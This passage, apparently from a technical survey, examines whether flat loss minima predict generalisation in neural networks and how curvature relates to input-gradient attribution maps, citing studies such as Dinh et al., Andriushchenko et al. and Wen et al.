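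Dinh and colleagues proved that this happens in ReLU networks generally. Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent whose largest eigenvalue is as large as one likes, so every network that generalises well has an arbitrarily sharp counterpart that generalises equally well. In a deep network, rescaling whole layers can make many eigenvalues large at once. The 1997 definition, which measures flatness as the volume of the connected region with nearly constant loss, has a different flaw: it makes every minimum with non-zero weight matrices infinitely flat. The region around $(1,1)$, for example, extends along the hyperbola without end. Dinh and colleagues found no such problem with one of Keskar's measures, the largest rise in the loss within a random subspace.

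The two-weight network also shows the gap in the shifted-copy argument. Suppose the correct answer for $x=1$ on new data is 1.1. The test loss is then $\tfrac12(0.1)^2=0.005$ at all three settings. To reach a training loss of 0.005, the weights must move about 0.071 from $(1,1)$ but only about 0.010 from $(10,0.1)$. The squared shift shrinks by the same factor as the curvature grows, so the bound is 0.005 at both settings.

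### Which directions survive rescaling

Rescaling turns the Hessian into $DHD$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive factors. If $Hu=0$, then $DHD$ sends $D^{-1}u$ to zero. Each exactly flat direction therefore has a counterpart after rescaling, so the number of such directions stays the same. The number of non-zero eigenvalues also stays the same, but their size and order can change.

A second neuron is enough to reverse the order. Let

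$$f=v_a\max(0,w_aa)+v_b\max(0,w_bb),$$

with two training examples, $(a,b)=(1,0)$ with target 4 and $(0,1)$ with target 1, and let the loss be the average of the halved squared errors. At $w_a=v_a=2$ and $w_b=v_b=1$ the eigenvalues are 4, 1, 0 and 0. The steepest direction changes the weights on $a$, which also has the larger gradient score for positive inputs, 4 against 1. Now change $w_b$ to 10 and $v_b$ to 0.1. The function and the scores stay the same, but the eigenvalues become 50.005, 4, 0 and 0, and the steepest direction belongs to $b$.

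An exactly flat direction is therefore a change that the training data leave undetermined, however the network is scaled. Which direction is steepest does depend on scale, and so does whether a direction is nearly flat, since rescaling can make a small positive eigenvalue large. In a ReLU network, rescaling single neurons could also change the order in which the K-FAC edit of Merullo and colleagues deletes components, without changing the original model's outputs.

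In practice, training constrains the scale. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $w_1^2-w_2^2$ almost constant, so training that starts from two equal positive weights ends near $(1,1)$. This constraint may be why steep eigenvectors often line up with something recognisable, such as a decision boundary. Their ranking still depends on the starting weights and the training method as well as the features.

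### Measures that ignore scale

The natural repair is to measure each weight's change relative to its size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, used a measure of this kind called adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues had introduced in 2021. For weights $w$ it is

$$\max_{\|\delta/|w|\|\le\rho}L(w+\delta)-L(w),$$

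with the division done weight by weight. For small changes around a minimum, this amounts to multiplying each Hessian entry $H_{jk}$ by $|w_j||w_k|$. In the two-weight network all four entries become 1, so the trace is 2 at every point of the hyperbola.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. If a classifier classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its final weights by a large number drives both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing any decision. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also computed a version that first divides the class scores by their standard deviation.

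Another repair is relative flatness, which the next section covers and which tracks generalisation according to *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026). *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead replaces ordinary distance between parameters with one based on the Fisher information and derives a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training loss. The constant in that bound grows with the square of the dimension, so the bound may be uninformative for large models.

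Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, notes that there is no generally agreed definition of flatness, and that even the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian can miss differences in flatness. For the function $x_2^2+x_1^2x_2^4$, this eigenvalue is 2 everywhere along the line of minima $x_2=0$, but the function rises more slowly around the origin than around any other point on the line. Josz instead compares how much the function can vary within small balls around each point. For the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, the flattest minima by this definition are those where the two weights have equal magnitude, so the definition favours one scale rather than treating all rescaled versions of the network as equally flat.

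### A large test of adaptive sharpness

Removing the dependence on scale answers the objection of Dinh and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the new measure predicts anything. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, and a weak one, that the models with the lowest sharpness generalise well, even if some sharp models do too.

They compared only models with the same architecture and measured them on the same training examples. Their main measure of sharpness was the largest rise in the loss on groups of 256 examples when each weight could change by a small fraction of its size, 0.2 per cent in the ImageNet tests. They summarised the results with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model had the higher error minus the share in which it had the lower error. A value of 1 would mean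 that the flatter model had the lower error in every pair.

| Models | What differed between them | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Weight decay, dropout, data augmentation and other settings | Near zero or negative |
| 72 ImageNet classifiers based on CLIP | Learning rate, length of training and other settings | No useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on altered images |
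| 50 BERT language models | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | The same | −0.68 without normalised scores |

Test error among the ImageNet transformers ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, which was wide enough to test whether sharpness predicts it. With normalised scores, sharpness separated the models trained with dropout or a similar technique from the rest, but the two groups did not show a matching difference in test error.

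The BERT models were trained to determine whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences but very differently on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on shortcuts. On one part of HANS, their error rates ranged from about 45 to 95 per cent, and sharpness did not predict which models would do badly.

Among the CLIP models, which were pre-trained on a far larger collection of images than ImageNet, the flatter ones did worse on sketches and other unusual images. A high learning rate in later training produces flatter minima but also overwrites more of the pre-trained features that help with such images. Adaptive sharpness also followed the learning rate closely in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Flatness looks like a good or bad predictor of generalisation depending on whether a high learning rate helps or harms performance.

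The CIFAR-10 experiments were the closest to the older studies that had supported the claim. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 models of each architecture and kept those with at most 1 per cent training error. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter models had lower test error, but this relationship did not hold across augmentation settings. Transformers showed no strong positive relationship between sharpness and test error, even when trained with the same augmentation.

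They also argued that no single measure could work for all data. Their example was a linear model whose weight on input $i$ is a product, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a suitable rescaling, the average rise in the loss depends on the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, and the worst-case rise depends on the largest of them. A model with $\beta=(2,0,0,0)$ is therefore flatter on average than one with $\beta=(1,1,1,1)$, because its sum is 2 rather than 4, but it is sharper in the worst case, because its largest entry is 2 rather than 1. The sum is the better guide to generalisation when only a few inputs matter for the true rule, and the maximum is better when many matter equally. On an artificial task where 90 per cent of the true weights were zero, a version of the average-case measure reached a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss.

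These comparisons used trained models that differed in several ways at once. They are strong evidence against sharpness as a general predictor, but they do not show whether lowering sharpness with everything else held fixed would help.

### When the flattest solutions memorise

Some sharp networks generalise, but it could still be true that all the flattest ones do. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, showed that even this depends on small details of the architecture. In their main task, each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two, so the other $d-2$ numbers are irrelevant. They measured sharpness by the trace and trained with SAM on one example at a time, a method that existing theory connects with a low trace. The experiments used $d = 30$ and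 100 training examples.

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM find a solution that generalises? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, which lets the neuron switch on at any threshold. With biases, the network can have a separate neuron for each training example, with weights that point towards that example and a threshold just low enough for the example to switch it on. Such a network fits every training example and outputs zero on every other input. With $d=30$ there are more than a billion possible inputs, so it fails on practically all of them.

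Its flatness follows from a short calculation. For squared error and an exact fit, the trace is $\tfrac2n\sum_i\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2$. If one neuron with value $h$ and outgoing weight $v$ produces the output $y=vh$, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|^2=v^2\|x'\|^2+h^2\ge2\|x'\||y|,$$

where $x'$ is the input with an extra 1 for the bias. The same lower bound holds when several neurons are on. In this task $\|x'\|=\sqrt{31}$ and $|y|=1$, so no exact fit can have a trace below $4\sqrt{31}\approx22.3$. The memorising network reaches this value if its weights are balanced. Its incoming weights are enormous, because each neuron must climb from zero to its full value over a tiny distance, but they don't appear in the formula.

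A network of four neurons, one for each combination of signs of the first two inputs, computes the correct rule everywhere and also has a trace of 22.3. At a training example, its gradient scores are non-zero only for the first two inputs. In the memorising network, if each neuron's weight vector points in the direction of its example, all 30 inputs get equally large scores, and these grow without limit as the neurons become more selective. Minimal sharpness therefore does not determine which input features a network uses.

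Without biases the trick fails, because a neuron cannot single out one input. A neuron that is off for an input $x$ is on for $-x$, unless its boundary passes through both, so it responds to about half of all possible inputs. Wen and colleagues proved that the flattest networks without biases have an expected squared error of at most about $d/n$ on new data, up to logarithmic factors.

The training results agreed with the theory in the first three cases. With biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but it generalised far worse. Its accuracy on new data began to fall after 4,000 passes through the training set.

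The next network uses layer normalisation, which in this version divides the hidden values for each example by their overall length. Memorising networks are again among the flattest solutions, but SAM surprisingly found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. Low sharpness cannot explain this result, because both kinds of solution have the same minimal trace. Something else about SAM's path through parameter space must favour the general rule, but Wen and colleagues did not identify it.

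### Stable minima in high dimensions

Gradient descent cannot settle at every minimum, which limits how far the rescaling objection applies to trained networks. Near a minimum, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector of the loss's Hessian by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the displacement grows with every step. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out $(10,0.1)$ in the two-weight network, where $\lambda$ is 100.01 and the limit is 20. This instability may also push training towards flatter regions, as Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts argue in work described in the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*.

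Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, asked how well the remaining minima generalise. For a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs lie within distance $R$ of the origin, they proved that

$$\sum_k|v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,g_k\le\frac{\lambda_{\max}}2-\frac12+(R+1)\sqrt{2L},$$

where $w_k$ and $v_k$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $k$. Rescaling does not change the product $|v_k|\|w_k\|$, so low curvature does limit the function itself. The limit is only as strong as the factor $g_k$, however, which involves the square of the share of training examples that switch the neuron on. A neuron that responds to very few examples can have huge weights and hardly affect the curvature.

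Such neurons are easy to build in high dimensions. For inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, $g_k$ shrinks like $(1-t)^{d+2}$ as the distance $t$ from the centre to the neuron's boundary approaches 1. At $t=0.9$, this expression is $10^{-3}$ in one dimension and $10^{-12}$ in ten. The neurons cut the data into small pieces and fit each piece separately, which Liang and colleagues call "neural shattering".

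Flat solutions generalise with enough data, but the amount required grows exponentially with dimension. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the worst-case generalisation gap shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. In ten dimensions, cutting this bound by a factor of ten requires about 316,000 times as much data. For networks with small weights, the known guarantee shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, so the same tenfold reduction requires 10,000 times as much data.

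In one experiment, a network with 2,048 neurons learned a linear function of ten inputs from 512 examples, with noise of variance 1 in the targets. At a learning rate of 0.9, the largest eigenvalue stayed around 2.2, but each neuron responded to at most about 10 per cent of the examples. The mean squared error against the noise-free targets was 1.105, so the network had fitted the noise. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055. The two runs differ in both learning rate and weight decay, so they don't isolate the effect of flatness, but the first is a clear example of a flat minimum that overfits.

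### The role of the data

Real images have thousands of dimensions, yet networks learn from them with far less data than these bounds suggest. A follow-up paper, *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025), attributes the difference to the shape of the data, specifically how easily a neuron's boundary can separate a few examples from the rest.

Data on the surface of a sphere is the worst case, since a hyperplane can separate any single point from the rest. A network with at most one neuron per example can then fit any labels, including random ones, with a largest eigenvalue of at most $1+(D^2+2)/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $D$ is the largest label in absolute value. Without an output bias, the bound falls to $(D^2+2)/n$, which is at most 0.003 for 1,000 examples with labels between −1 and 1. Each neuron is active on only one example,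 so averaging over the examples reduces the curvature it contributes, as it does for memorised text.

The other extreme is data that lie on a few lines or planes within a larger space. A neuron's boundary can cut a line only at a point, however many dimensions surround it. For such data, Liang and colleagues proved a bound whose rate depends on the dimension of the planes, not of the whole space. They also trained the same kind of network on noisy targets in 50 dimensions. Its error against the noise-free targets was 1.02, about the variance of the noise, when the inputs lay on a sphere, and 0.07 when they lay on 20 lines.

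MNIST digits fall in between, since they only roughly follow such low-dimensional shapes. Networks trained on 30,000 of them, with targets generated by an artificial rule plus noise, fitted little of the noise for tens of thousands of steps, while networks given random Gaussian inputs fitted it quickly. Errors were largest for images at the edge of the data, which a single cut can separate from most of the others.

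*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) gives the strongest recent result in favour of flatness. To account for scale, they measure each solution by the lowest trace it can reach through rescaling. In the two-weight network, this minimum is 2 for every point on the hyperbola. Rescaling can make a good solution arbitrarily sharp, but it cannot make a bad one flatter than its minimum.

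In their setting, the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends on only a few directions in input space. They define a class of bad solutions whose first-layer weights point almost entirely away from those directions. For ReLU networks, the lowest trace of such a solution is at least about $\sqrt n$ times the smallest possible trace, or 100 times for 10,000 examples. They also prove that all the flattest solutions generalise, provided that a similar network can represent the target almost exactly and the labels contain almost no noise. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 neurons, the standard deviation of the noise would have to be around 0.0007, ignoring constants, whereas it was 1 in the shattering experiment.

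The memorising networks of Wen and colleagues need every training point to be a corner of the data cloud. Vardhan and colleagues consider this unlikely for Gaussian inputs, and so argue that these networks do not threaten this result, but in high dimensions it is almost certain. In 100 dimensions, a Gaussian input has length about 10, while other inputs typically extend only about 1 in its direction. A neuron with weights aligned to one example and a bias that sets its threshold just below 10 can therefore activate on that example and no other. This makes Vardhan and colleagues' claim that the theorems extend to networks with biases doubtful.

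Their experiments do not settle the question, because they optimised only the output weights. They drew the first-layer weights at random, with a chosen overlap with the true directions, so training could not fit any neuron's input weights to a particular example. Even so, the flattest solution failed to generalise in one case where they expected it to succeed, a ReLU network whose target depended on a single direction.

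Sharpness is therefore most useful for comparing networks that share an architecture, a data set and most of a training recipe. Even then it can fail to predict generalisation, as it did for transformers. Low sharpness does not guarantee good performance on new data unless something else, such as the absence of biases or the shape of the data, stops neurons from isolating single examples. The scale of the weights alone may also make sharpness high.

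## From flat minima to small input gradients

A network's first layer multiplies the input by its weights, so sharpness, which measures sensitivity to the parameters, is related to the gradient scores, which measure sensitivity to the input. Ma and Ying (2021) used this relationship in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* to show that a flat minimum has small input gradients at the training examples if its first-layer weights are not too large. Their bound limits the combined size of the gradient scores but does not determine how they are distributed across the input features.

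### Deriving the bound

Write the network as $f(x)=h(W_1x)$, where $W_1$ is the matrix of first-layer weights and $h$ is everything after it. Let $q$ be the list of derivatives of the output with respect to the entries of $W_1x$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{W_1}f=q\,x^{\top},\qquad \nabla_xf=W_1^{\top}q.$$

The gradient with respect to the weights has the entry $q_kx_j$ in row $k$ and column $j$, so its length (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is $\|q\|\|x\|$. The gradient with respect to the input has length at most $\|W_1\|\|q\|$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Eliminating $\|q\|$ gives

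$$\|\nabla_xf\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|.$$

At an exact fit, with the halved squared error as the loss, the trace of the Hessian is the mean squared length of the gradient with respect to all the parameters. The first-layer weights are only some of the parameters, so their gradient cannot be longer than the full one. Therefore

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|^2\le\frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

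The left side is the sum of the squared gradient scores, averaged over the training examples.

Ma and Ying compared the two gradients in a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST and a VGG-11 convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Across solutions found with different learning rates and batch sizes, the two gradients were strongly correlated, and large learning rates and small batches tended to make both small.

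They then extended the argument to inputs near the training examples. A small change $d$ to the input has the same effect as a small change to the first-layer weights, because

$$W_1(x+d)=\Big(W_1+\frac{W_1d\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\Big)x.$$

If the parameter gradient stays moderate close to the minimum, the input gradient stays moderate close to each training example, and the output cannot change much there. This bounds the error on new data only if most new inputs lie close to some training example. That is plausible when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, but not when they fill a high-dimensional space. Liang and colleagues found the same divide for stable minima.

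The theory also predicts how flat a minimum must be for SGD to stay there, but the prediction is weak. With learning rate $\eta$, the mean squared gradient for each parameter can be at most $2/\eta$, so the trace over all $p$ parameters can be at most $2p/\eta$. For 100,000 parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, that allows a trace of two million.

### The factor in front of the trace

The two-weight network from the previous section, $f(x)=w_2\max(0,w_1x)$ with the single example $x=1$, shows how loose the bound can be. Its input gradient is $w_1w_2=1$ at every exact fit, and the bound is $w_1^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$.

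| Weights $(w_1,w_2)$ | Trace | True squared input gradient | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $(10,0.1)$ | 100.01 | 1 | 10,001 |
| $(0.1,10)$ | 100.01 | 1 | 1.0001 |

The two sharp settings have the same trace, but their bounds differ by a factor of 10,000, and the flattest setting does not have the lowest bound. All of the slack comes from replacing the first layer's share of the trace with the whole trace. The gradient with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2$, so using only the first layer's share would give a bound of $w_1^2w_2^2=1$, which is exact at every setting.

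Ma and Ying reply that training does not produce such lopsided networks, because it tends to keep neighbouring layers balanced. In their FashionMNIST network, $\|W_1\|$ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over 20,000 steps and then levelled off at 2.27. This suggests that training avoids extreme rescaling, although the factor in the bound still grew almost fivefold.

Large first-layer weights can also appear in networks that no one has rescaled. The memorising network of Wen and colleagues has the lowest possible trace, but its gradient scores can be arbitrarily large. This is consistent with the bound because its incoming weights can be arbitrarily large too. Flatness therefore guarantees small input gradients only if the first-layer weights are also limited in size.

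### Sensitivity at every layer

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, most recently revised in February 2026, try to repair the bound by using all the layers. For each layer they measure how strongly the final output responds to a small change in that layer's input, taking the most sensitive direction and averaging over the training examples. They then add up the layers. If $x_i^l$ is the input to layer $l$ on example $i$, this network-wide sensitivity is at most

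$$\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i}\sum_{l}\frac{\|W_l\|^2}{\|x_i^l\|^2}}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H)}.$$

Since every layer's weights now appear on both sides of the bound, no single layer's weights dominate, and the bound discards little of the trace. Chen and colleagues call low sensitivity "compression" because a low-sensitivity network maps a small cloud of inputs to an even smaller cloud of outputs. They derive similar bounds for the factor by which the network shrinks a small volume of inputs.

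Rescaling still affects this version. In the two-weight network, the network-wide sensitivity is $1+w_2$, which is 2 at $(1,1)$, 1.1 at $(10,0.1)$ and 11 at $(0.1,10)$. The corresponding bounds are 2, about 100 and about 1,000. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and show that Tsuzuku and colleagues' 2019 measure avoids it. This measure multiplies the norm of each layer's weights by the square root of that layer's trace and adds up the results. It bounds a sum of the layers' sensitivities, each weighted by the typical size of that layer's input. In the two-weight network, the measure and the weighted sum both equal 2 at all three settings.

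For their main test, Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks of each of three kinds, varying the learning rate, the batch size and the starting weights. Sharpness correlated positively with the sensitivity of the output to the input in all three kinds. But in the fully connected networks, the first-layer bound correlated negatively with the quantity it is supposed to limit, whereas a version that used only the first layer's share of the trace correlated positively. The argument fails at the same step for the two-weight network. The network-wide bound correlated positively with the network-wide sensitivity in every case.

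They also followed VGG-11 networks during training. Once the training loss was close to zero, sharpness and sensitivity fell together. But with a batch size of 32, volume kept shrinking after sharpness had stopped falling at about 50,000 steps, so something other than flatness must have contributed.

In the largest comparison, Chen and colleagues studied 181 pretrained vision transformers and variants from a public library. To adjust for scale, they used adaptive sharpness and multiplied the sensitivity by the length of the input. Flatter models were generally less sensitive, but some model families, such as MobileViT, formed clusters far from the trend. Without the adjustments for scale, the correlation did not appear.

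These transformers were trained on cross-entropy. The theory does not hold for that loss, and large weights alone can make it look flat. Chen and colleagues therefore passed each model's class scores through a sigmoid, which maps them to values between 0 and 1, and computed sharpness from the squared error. So the result concerns the curvature of a loss that the models were never trained on. A sigmoid's output also barely changes when scores are extreme, which lowers both sharpness and sensitivity in confident models and could produce part of the trend.

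Chen and colleagues conclude that sharpness measures compression rather than generalisation. Their results support this, since sharpness correlated more closely with the compression measures than with the generalisation gap. When a language model searches a long document for one fact, compression can help by making the model ignore a typo in the question, but it can hurt if the model also ignores a change in which fact the question asks for.

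### Relative flatness

The trick of trading a change of input for a change of weights works at any layer. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, built a theory on it in 2021. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of internal features entering a layer, $w$ the layer's weight matrix and $g$ the rest of the network. For any matrix $A$,

$$g\big(w(\varphi(x)+A\varphi(x))\big)=g\big((w+wA)\varphi(x)\big).$$

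For example, if $A$ increases the third feature by 10 per cent, the output changes as it would if all the weights applied to that feature increased by 10 per cent. The same change of weights reproduces the change of features on every example, which is not true of Ma and Ying's trick.

Petzka and colleagues ask how much the training loss rises under small changes of this kind, and approximate the answer by relative flatness,

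$$R(w)=\sum_{s,s'}(w_s\cdot w_{s'})\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $w_s$ is row $s$ of the weight matrix and $H_{s,s'}$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights in rows $s$ and $s'$. Despite the name, a low value means a flat minimum. Rescaling whole layers leaves $R$ unchanged. In the two-weight network, $R=w_1^2w_2^2=1$ for either layer at every exact fit.

In a linear model with one output, the relative flatness $R$ is the squared length of the weight vector times the trace. The four models with a duplicated input all have a trace of 2.25, but $R$ is 11.25 for $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,1,2)$, 6.75 for $(1,1,1)$ and 78.75 for $(5,1,-3)$. It is lowest for the model that splits the credit equally between the two copies. That model has the lowest average error over the two candidate rules, although it is not the best model under either one.

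Inferring generalisation from relative flatness requires two assumptions. The training examples must represent the data well in the space of internal features, and the correct label must stay the same when the features change slightly. The second assumption is reasonable for recognising objects in photographs, but it fails for regression problems like the linear model, where any change in $a$ changes the target.

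Studies disagree about how well flatness predicts generalisation. Petzka and colleagues report that relative flatness correlates with generalisation on CIFAR-10 more strongly than competing measures, while Chen and colleagues found a weak and sometimes negative correlation in their sets of 100 networks. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) criticises a proxy for relative flatness in a classifier's last layer, because adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes no prediction but can make the proxy arbitrarily large. Subtracting the class average from the weights first removes the problem. Opazo also shows that a robustness guarantee based on the proxy can underestimate a rise in the loss by a factor of more than 210, because the derivatives of the loss average to zero over the examples at a minimum but need not be zero for each example.

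### What curvature implies for gradient scores

The identity of Petzka and colleagues leads to an exact link between curvature and attribution when $\varphi(x)$ is the input itself. Take one input feature $j$ and increase all the first-layer weights that read it by a fraction $\alpha$. The effect is the same as replacing $x_j$ with $(1+\alpha)x_j$, so the output changes at the rate $x_j\,\partial f/\partial x_j$, which is the gradient-times-input score. At an exact fit with halved squared error, the second derivative of the loss with respect to $\alpha$ is therefore

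$$E\left[\Big(x_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2\right].$$

Each input feature has its own direction in parameter space, and the feature's mean squared score is the curvature along that direction, measured in proportional steps. Measuring curvature this way corrects a fault of the plain Hessian in the linear model. When the target was $b$ alone, the Hessian's steepest eigenvector involved the unused inputs $a$ and $c$, but the proportional curvatures are 0 for $a$ and $c$ and 0.25 for $b$.

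Each of these directions shows how much the loss rises when only one feature's weights change. The directions are usually not eigenvectors. In the model $(1,1,1)$, changing the weight on $c$ alone raises the loss, but moving that weight to $a$ leaves the loss unchanged.

Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of these mean squared scores over all input features is at most the adaptive sharpness times the number of neurons in the first layer, so the bound is weak for a wide network.

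A limit on the total squared gradient does not determine how the features share it. The models $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,1,2)$ have the same Hessian, weight norm, relative flatness and total squared gradient, which is 5. In the first, $a$ has a score of 2 and $c$ a score of 0, and in the second these scores are reversed. In an image of 784 pixels, a total squared gradient of 1 could come from one pixel with a score of 1 or from all 784 with scores of about 0.036 each.

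Integrated gradients depend even less on flatness. If the network fits a training example exactly, then by completeness the example's scores add up to its target minus the output on the baseline. Flattening the minimum can therefore shrink that sum only by changing the baseline output. The scores also average gradients along a path that may pass far from any training example, where Ma and Ying's bound no longer applies.

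### The stability of attribution maps

A small gradient can still change direction abruptly from one input to the next. How fast it changes depends on the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the input, $\partial^2f/\partial x_j\partial x_k$. This matrix has one row for each input feature, whereas the Hessian of the loss has one for each parameter. In a linear model, the matrix of input derivatives is zero, so the gradient scores are the same for every input, however sharp the minimum is.

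Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how unstable the attribution maps of ordinary image classifiers are. They searched for barely visible changes to photographs that would leave the network's output almost the same but turn its attribution map into a chosen target. In one case, they made the map for a picture of a dog resemble the map for a picture of a cat. The attack worked on six attribution methods, including all three defined in the opening section. Across 100 images for each method, the predicted class never changed, and the class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001.

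Their explanation concerns the surface of inputs that share one output value. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. For the gradient scaled to length 1, written $n$, they proved that

$$\|n(x)-n(x')\|\le|\kappa_{\max}|\,d(x,x'),$$

where $\kappa_{\max}$ is the strongest bending of the surface nearby and $d$ is the distance between the two inputs measured along it.

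The surface of a ReLU network can have corners, where the gradient changes abruptly. For example, the network $f=x_2+\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ outputs the larger of its two inputs. It gives 1.01 at both $(1.01,1)$ and $(1,1.01)$, but the gradient scores are $(1,0)$ at the first point and $(0,1)$ at the second. Both gradients have length 1, so any limit on gradient size that allows one also allows the other.

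Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing the map from a copy of the network in which a smooth function, $\tfrac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta t})$, replaces each ReLU. A smaller $\beta$ rounds the corners more and reduces the upper limit on the bending. With $\beta=1$, about the value they recommend, the scores in the example become 0.5025 and 0.4975 at one point and the reverse at the other, so the map is nearly stable. But the smoothed copy outputs about 1.70 instead of 1.01, so the stable map describes a somewhat different function from the one that made the prediction.

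Changing the training instead of the map avoids this mismatch. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start from a single neuron, $f=\sigma(w\cdot x)$, for which

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le\sup|\sigma''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|.$$

Stability therefore depends on the curvature of the activation function and the size of the weights. They expected adversarial training to help. This method changes each training input, within a small limit, to raise the loss as much as possible, and trains the network to classify the changed input correctly. They also tried adding a block after the network's first stage to blur the feature maps.

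On FashionMNIST, adversarial training concentrated the gradient scores on fewer pixels, raising the Gini index, a measure of inequality, from 0.54 to 0.74. The maps also changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image. But relative output instability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores, worsened from 11.03 to 13.12. Blurring reduced it to 11.77 and kept the Gini index at 0.73. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but the differences were much smaller. Blurring did not bring the instability of plain gradients back down to the level of ordinary training on any of the three datasets.

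Adversarial training makes the class scores change less, and the instability score divides by that change, so it can get worse even if the maps do not move more. The improvement under random noise suggests that this explains at least part of the worse score.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate the maps. Their average trust in the model's classification, on a five-point scale, was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. On FashionMNIST, the ordinary network was 89.9 per cent accurate and the blurred one 80.3 per cent, so the students placed more trust in the model with cleaner maps even though it was less accurate.

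### Whether large gradients mark the features that matter

A stable map with small scores can still point to the wrong pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with large gradients matter more for the prediction than pixels with small ones. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient scores.
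2. Make one copy of the data that keeps only a chosen share of the pixels, those with the largest scores, and sets the rest to zero.
3. Make another copy that keeps the same share of pixels with the smallest scores.
4. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the test accuracy on the small-score copy from the accuracy on the large-score copy.

A positive score supports the assumption, and a random ranking scores zero on average. Fully connected networks scored positive on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but did no better than random rankings on FashionMNIST for most fractions of pixels kept. ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet scored negative whenever the copies kept less than 40 per cent of the pixels, which means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks scored positive on all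 four data sets, and allowing larger alterations during training raised their scores.

The accuracy of the retrained networks shows how much information the remaining pixels hold, but the original network may have used different information. The pattern of blanked-out pixels can also reveal the shape of an object. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a data set in which they knew which part of each image determined the label. Each image stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern, in random order. Networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted the pattern as well as the digit.

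When the digit was always at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gradient on one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. They proved that leakage occurs in a simplified setting, where the gradient of a network with one very wide hidden layer is equally large at every place the signal can appear and zero elsewhere.

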